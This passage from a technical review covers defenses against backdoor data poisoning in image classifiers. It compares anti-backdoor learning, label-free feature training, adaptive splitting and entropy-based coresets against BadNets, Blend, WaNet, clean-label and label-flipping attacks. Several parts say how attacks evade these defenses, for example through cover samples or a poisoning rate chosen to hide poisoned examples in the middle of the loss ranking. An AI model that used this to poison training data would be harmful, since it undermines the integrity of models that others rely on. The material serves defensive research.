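Adversarial training is unreliable by itself. On MNIST digits with the patch at a 15% poisoning rate, models trained this way classified only 0.3% of triggered digits correctly, compared with 98% for PRL alone. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* found that adversarial training with common perturbations works only against some trigger patterns, and that the type and size of the perturbations matter.

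*Label noise analysis meets adversarial training* (2023) combines the two methods in its title to defend federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without revealing their data. It adds artificial label noise resembling backdoor and label-flipping attacks to the participants' models to make them more resistant.

Zhang and colleagues combine adversarial training with a form of small-loss selection that takes similar numbers of examples from each class. They balance the classes because label errors can make one class dominate. In one of their CIFAR-10 training sets, one class had 27,634 of the 50,000 labels, and ordinary selection chose mostly from it. With 60% random label errors, their method reached 82% to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with all seven kinds of added pattern, including the one that reduced DivideMix to 13%.

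Balanced selection could make an ordinary backdoor worse. Suppose a training set has 5,000 real cats, and an attacker adds a trigger to 2,500 pictures from other classes and labels them "cat". If the network learns the trigger first, the poisoned pictures will have the lowest loss, so a method that keeps the 4,000 lowest-loss pictures in each class will keep all 2,500 of them and only 1,500 real cats. The defense would then depend on adversarial training to stop the network from learning the trigger early.

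## Defenses that change or exploit the learning order

Some backdoor defenses work only if the network learns the poisoned examples at a particular point in training, so their successes and failures are evidence about what causes the learning order. Anti-backdoor learning looks for examples that the network fits unusually early. Other methods withhold labels for part of training, which makes the network fit poisoned examples slowly, as it does randomly mislabeled ones. The results suggest that a network usually needs the attacker's labels to turn a trigger into a strong feature. They also show that when poisoned examples are rare, the network can stop learning them earlier than other examples even though the attack still works.

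### Unlearning the examples with the lowest loss

Li and colleagues based anti-backdoor learning on their loss curves. It takes 100 epochs and has four steps:

1. Train on all examples for 20 epochs, with a floor that keeps the loss from settling near zero.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss as probably poisoned.
3. Train on the full set for another 60 epochs to improve accuracy.
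4. For the last 20 epochs, lower the loss on the other examples but raise it on the isolated ones, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and target class.

The floor replaces the loss $\ell$ with $\mathrm{sign}(\ell-0.5)\,\ell$, so training raises any loss that falls below 0.5. In a CIFAR-10 run with 10% BadNets poisoning, all of the isolated examples were poisoned. Without the floor, only 26% were, because by epoch 20 the network had also fitted many clean pictures almost perfectly. The floor preserves the poisoned examples' temporary lead long enough to isolate them. The formula doesn't fully explain why, since it also raises the loss on poisoned examples when that loss falls below 0.5.

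Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% without reducing average clean accuracy. It is less reliable in other setups. Zhao and Wressnegger ran it with its default settings on a ResNet-18 and measured an average attack success rate of 25.6% over eight attacks. For some of these attacks, the results varied widely between runs.

The unlearning step also tests gradient coherence. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 isolated BadNets examples and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time, because about 4,500 poisoned examples remained. When they instead unlearned the 500 by raising the loss on them, the success rate fell to 3%, although the other 4,500 were still in the training set. Unlearning some poisoned examples evidently undoes what the network learned from the rest, as expected if their gradients point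 the same way.

Li and colleagues point out that Shen and Sanghavi, who found the opposite learning order, studied only simple BadNets attacks. The type of attack is unlikely to explain the difference, because BadNets was among the attacks learned fastest in Li and colleagues' own loss curves. Shen and Sanghavi's much lower poisoning rate is a better explanation.

### The same rule without a backdoor

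Small-loss selection keeps the examples with the lowest loss because they are probably labeled correctly, while anti-backdoor learning unlearns them because they are probably poisoned. A low loss shows only that the network can predict the label from something in the image, which could be the object or the backdoor trigger.

If a training set has random label errors and no backdoor, its lowest-loss examples are mostly typical pictures with correct labels. Anti-backdoor learning would push the network away from the right answer on these pictures and leave the random errors in the training set.

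Two studies found different effects of this on accuracy in tests on unpoisoned data. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.1% to 88.4%. Zhao and Wressnegger found that it fell from 94.6% to 83.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 62.2% to 37.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The two studies used different networks and training settings, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

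### Learning features without labels

A network normally learns what to detect in a picture and which label to give it at the same time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, separate the two:

1. Train all but the last layers without labels. The method, SimCLR, makes two randomly cropped, recolored and blurred copies of each picture. It trains the network to represent the two copies alike and different pictures differently.
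2. Freeze these layers and train the rest on all the labels for ten epochs. Treat the half of the examples with the lowest loss as credible.
3. Train the whole network with the labels of the credible half and only the pictures of the other half. Repeat the selection after every epoch.

Ordinary training would group a poisoned picture of a dog with other poisoned pictures, but after the first step the network represents it much like other pictures of dogs. Its label, "cat", therefore conflicts with the labels of similar pictures, just as a random error does, so its loss stays high and small-loss selection works again. With BadNets, only 8 of the 2,500 poisoned pictures were in the credible half.

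The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The label-consistent attack is the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues.

| Training | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 98.3% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Full defense, but with features learned from labels | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Steps 1 and 2 only, with cross-entropy | 5.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
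| Full defense | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The full defense lowered clean accuracy by two to four percentage points. The third row is the most informative about the learning order, because there the last layers trained on every poisoned label and still barely learned the backdoor. The poisoned pictures still shared a trigger and a label, so sharing them was not enough for the network to learn the backdoor. The network also needed a feature that responds strongly to the trigger, which it normally gets by learning features from labels. In the linear illustration, a weak response to the trigger corresponds to a small $b$.

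The comparison changes both the use of labels and the strength of the image alterations, though. Huang and colleagues note that SimCLR's strong alterations damage the trigger, while their ordinary training used only milder ones. Training with labels and the same strong alterations would separate the two effects.

*Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) also attributes backdoors partly to label supervision. It therefore omits the loss on the given labels and studies self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions. It warns that naively using predictions on poisoned data as labels can cancel the benefit. One likely reason is that a network that already responds to the trigger would reproduce the attacker's labels.

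Noise-robust losses work well with features learned without labels. Huang and colleagues used such a loss in the second step, and when they replaced it with generalized cross-entropy, the success rates of all four attacks stayed at or below 1.5%. Even with plain cross-entropy, the success rates fell to between 5% and 12%, so most of the protection comes from the features.

### Why clean-label attacks escape

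The defense relies on a conflict between a picture's appearance and its label, which clean-label attacks don't create. A cat picture with a patch and the label "cat" resembles other cat pictures, so its loss is low. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* that label-free training can even help the attacker. If only cats carry the trigger, the network can learn the trigger as a feature of cats.

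The label-consistent attack is an exception because its distorted cats look like other classes to a network. High loss was still a poor way to identify these pictures. When Huang and colleagues ranked the target class by loss, 43% of the 375 highest-loss pictures were poisoned, compared with 25% of the whole class. With BadNets, all 375 were poisoned.

Even so, only 13 of the 1,250 label-consistent examples were in the credible half. The target class was cats, which are among the hardest CIFAR-10 pictures to classify, so a single cutoff for all classes probably excluded most cats, clean or poisoned. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and Wressnegger used airplanes as the target and the defense still held the attack to 3.9% on average.

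### Withholding labels and then restoring them

The defense has also failed against dirty-label attacks. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, measured a 100% success rate for the Dynamic attack on CIFAR-10. Zhao and Wressnegger found success rates of at least 96% for all seven attacks they tried on Tiny-ImageNet.

Gao and colleagues blame the second step, in which the last layers train on the poisoned labels. But those layers can only use a trigger that the frozen features already represent. Either the network had learned the trigger during label-free training, or some poisoned examples entered the credible half and the network learned the trigger from their labels in the third step. If the first explanation is right, a network doesn't always need labels to learn a trigger.

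Their own method, adaptive splitting, starts with ten pictures per class that the defender knows are clean. For 60 epochs, the network trains with labels on these pictures and on a slowly growing set of low-loss examples, taken equally from each class, and without labels on all the other pictures. For the next 30 epochs, it uses the labels of the lowest-loss half of the whole training set. Poisoned pictures mostly keep a high loss during this time, but so do difficult clean pictures.

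To tell poisoned pictures from difficult clean ones, Gao and colleagues make a temporary copy of the network and train the copy's last three layers on all the labels for one epoch. With BadNets, the loss on poisoned pictures fell to almost zero, while the loss on difficult clean pictures fell much less. The method then restores the labels of the examples whose loss fell least and discards the copy.

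This temporary copy is the most direct evidence that labels matter. The network fitted the poisoned pictures slowly while it trained without their labels, but within one epoch once it trained with them. It had already learned most clean pictures by then, so rapid learning of the trigger does not require an untrained network. The comparison is also fairer than most because the poisoned and clean pictures both started with a high loss, although the clean ones were by definition difficult for the network.

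Adaptive splitting lowered the average success rate of six attacks on CIFAR-10 to 1.1%. Clean accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary training. The defense depends on keeping poisoned examples out of the labeled set early in training. It still worked when three of the 100 starting pictures were poisoned, but with four, Blend and the label-consistent attack succeeded at least about 99% of the time. A few poisoned examples in the labeled set may be enough for the network to start learning the trigger, after which other poisoned examples get a low loss and enter the set too.

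### Rare triggers and correctly labeled triggers

Guo and colleagues sort defenses into two groups by their assumptions. One group assumes that the network learns poisoned examples first, and the other assumes that withholding labels breaks the link between trigger and target. They tested both groups on a patch attack, a clean-label attack and an adaptive version of Blend, each at poisoning rates of 5% and 0.3%. Adaptive Blend includes cover samples, which are pictures that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels.

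The table shows the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 examples that each method flagged. Anti-backdoor learning isolated the 5% of the data with the lowest loss after ten epochs, so random selection would catch about 5% of the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues' method ("label-free features" in the table) flags about half the data, so random selection would catch about 50%.

| Method | Patch, 5% | Patch, 0.3% | Adaptive Blend, 5% | Adaptive Blend, 0.3% | Clean-label, 5% | Clean-label, 0.3% |
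|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | 95% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 1% |
| Label-free features | 99% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 30% | 64% |
| Label check | 1% | 5% | 98% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Label and distance checks | 99% | 100% | 96% | 86% | 93% | 93% |

The first row shows how strongly the learning order depends on the poisoning rate. At 5%, nearly all the patched examples were among the easiest in the training set. At 0.3%, the share among the easiest was slightly lower than expected by chance. The network no longer tended to learn the patch first, but it did learn it, since the attack succeeded on 99% of test pictures when no defense was used.

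With adaptive Blend, almost no poisoned examples had a very low loss at either rate. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the cover samples, which teach the network to ignore the trigger. In the linear illustration, cover samples spread evenly over the classes have no net effect on the trigger's contribution to the target logit at the first step. Once the model starts predicting "cat" whenever it detects the trigger, it misclassifies most of the cover samples, and their gradients then counteract the trigger's effect.

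The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because adaptive Blend also uses fainter, partly masked triggers in training. A WaNet test by Huang and colleagues comes closer, though it measured the attack's final success rate rather than learning order. On ImageNet pictures, adding correctly labeled warped pictures lowered that rate from 96% to 32%.

The clean-label results show that the two assumptions fail in different cases. At a 5% rate, selecting by low loss found 93% of the poisoned examples, while selecting by label-free features found fewer than chance would. When a cat image that contains the trigger is labeled "cat", both the cat and the trigger predict the label, so the network can learn the image early even though the label looks correct.

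Guo and colleagues' defense also needs ten clean pictures per class. It trains the network only on examples whose label matches the class of clean pictures they most resemble in the network's representation, and it makes the network unlearn examples that lie far from the clean pictures of their labeled class. Together, these two checks kept the success rates of all three attacks below 2%.

Guo and colleagues expect the label check to work when the network learns clean examples first. But it caught only 5% of the patched examples at the 0.3% rate, where searching for examples with low loss had also failed. A network may learn a trigger too late for the low-loss search to find the patched examples, yet too early for the label check to catch them.

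### Keeping the examples that stay uncertain

Anti-backdoor learning requires poisoned examples to have the lowest loss of all. Zhao and Wressnegger's method trains the final network from scratch on the examples that stayed most uncertain during an earlier training run. These examples form a coreset, a smaller set chosen to stand in for the full one. The method's requirement is weaker because poisoned examples only have to be less uncertain than those in the coreset.

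The method measures uncertainty by entropy. If the network gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

The entropy of a network's prediction is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the network is certain of one. After ten warm-up epochs, which determine the coreset's size, the method repeats three steps for 40 epochs. It trains the network on all the data, makes it partly unlearn the most uncertain examples, then rescales every example's entropy and adds it to a running total. The unlearning step trains the network toward much less confident targets. With ten classes, the assigned label gets a target probability of 0.19 and every other class gets 0.09. Unlearning widens the gap between difficult clean pictures and poisoned ones, which matters most for attacks that the network learns slowly, such as WaNet.

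On CIFAR-10 with eight attacks, the coresets contained 54% to 58% of the data. At most 0.54% of the selected pictures were poisoned. The average attack success rate was 1.8%, and clean accuracy was 94.4%, the same as with ordinary training. Adaptive Blend was the most successful attack, at 5.7%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the method reached 94.8% accuracy, so discarding the most certain examples did not reduce accuracy the way unlearning them did.

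### Training sets with both kinds of wrong label

None of these results comes from a training set with both poisoned examples and added random errors. In such a set, a very low loss can indicate a trigger, and a very high loss can indicate a labeling mistake. The table shows what each method would probably do if the network learned the poisoned examples early.

| Method | Poisoned examples | Random errors |
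|---|---|---|
| Small-loss selection | Keeps them | Removes most |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Unlearns them | Keeps them |
| Label-free features | Drops their labels | Drops their labels |
| Last stage of adaptive splitting | Excludes them | May restore their labels |
| Cumulative entropy | Excludes most | Unclear |

Adaptive splitting could restore the labels of random errors because it selects examples whose loss falls slowly, and random errors have no shared feature that would make their loss fall quickly. Their entropy is harder to predict because it doesn't depend on the assigned label. If the network gives "dog" a very high probability for a dog labeled "cat", the picture has a high loss but a low entropy. The entropy rises while the network memorizes the label and falls again afterward.

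A simple defense would be to discard the examples with the lowest and highest loss. Suppose a training set of 50,000 examples contains 2,500 poisoned examples that the network learns first and 7,500 random errors that it learns last. Discarding the 5,000 examples with the lowest loss and the 10,000 with the highest would remove every wrong label and keep 35,000 of the 40,000 clean examples. But an attacker could choose a poisoning rate at which the network learns the trigger about as fast as the clean classes, which would put many poisoned examples in the middle of the loss ranking.

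Random label errors may also make the reversal more likely. With a trigger of squared length 4 in the linear illustration, adding random wrong labels to another 40% of the training set lowers the poisoning rate needed for an early lead from about 2.6% to about 1.5%. The errors slow the learning of the clean classes but don't change the trigger's contribution.

Label-free features are the most promising approach for such data because they give both kinds of wrong label a high loss, so one cutoff can handle both. But the margin could be small, because with 40% random errors and 5% poisoning, only 55% of the labels are correct, and the method normally treats 50% of the examples as credible. Treating fewer as credible would be safer, and Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed fairly high even at 30%.

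Some attacks don't fit either category. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) examines one called FLIP, which changes only labels. Flipping 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 creates a backdoor that works on 99.7% of triggered test pictures, although no training picture contains an added trigger. Pictures with flipped labels gradually move into the target class in the network's representation, so a defense that inspects this representation relies on a network that has already learned from the attacker's labels. The attack wouldn't affect features learned without labels, since it leaves the pictures unchanged. With those features, the flipped labels should look like ordinary labeling errors, at least where they contradict what the pictures show.
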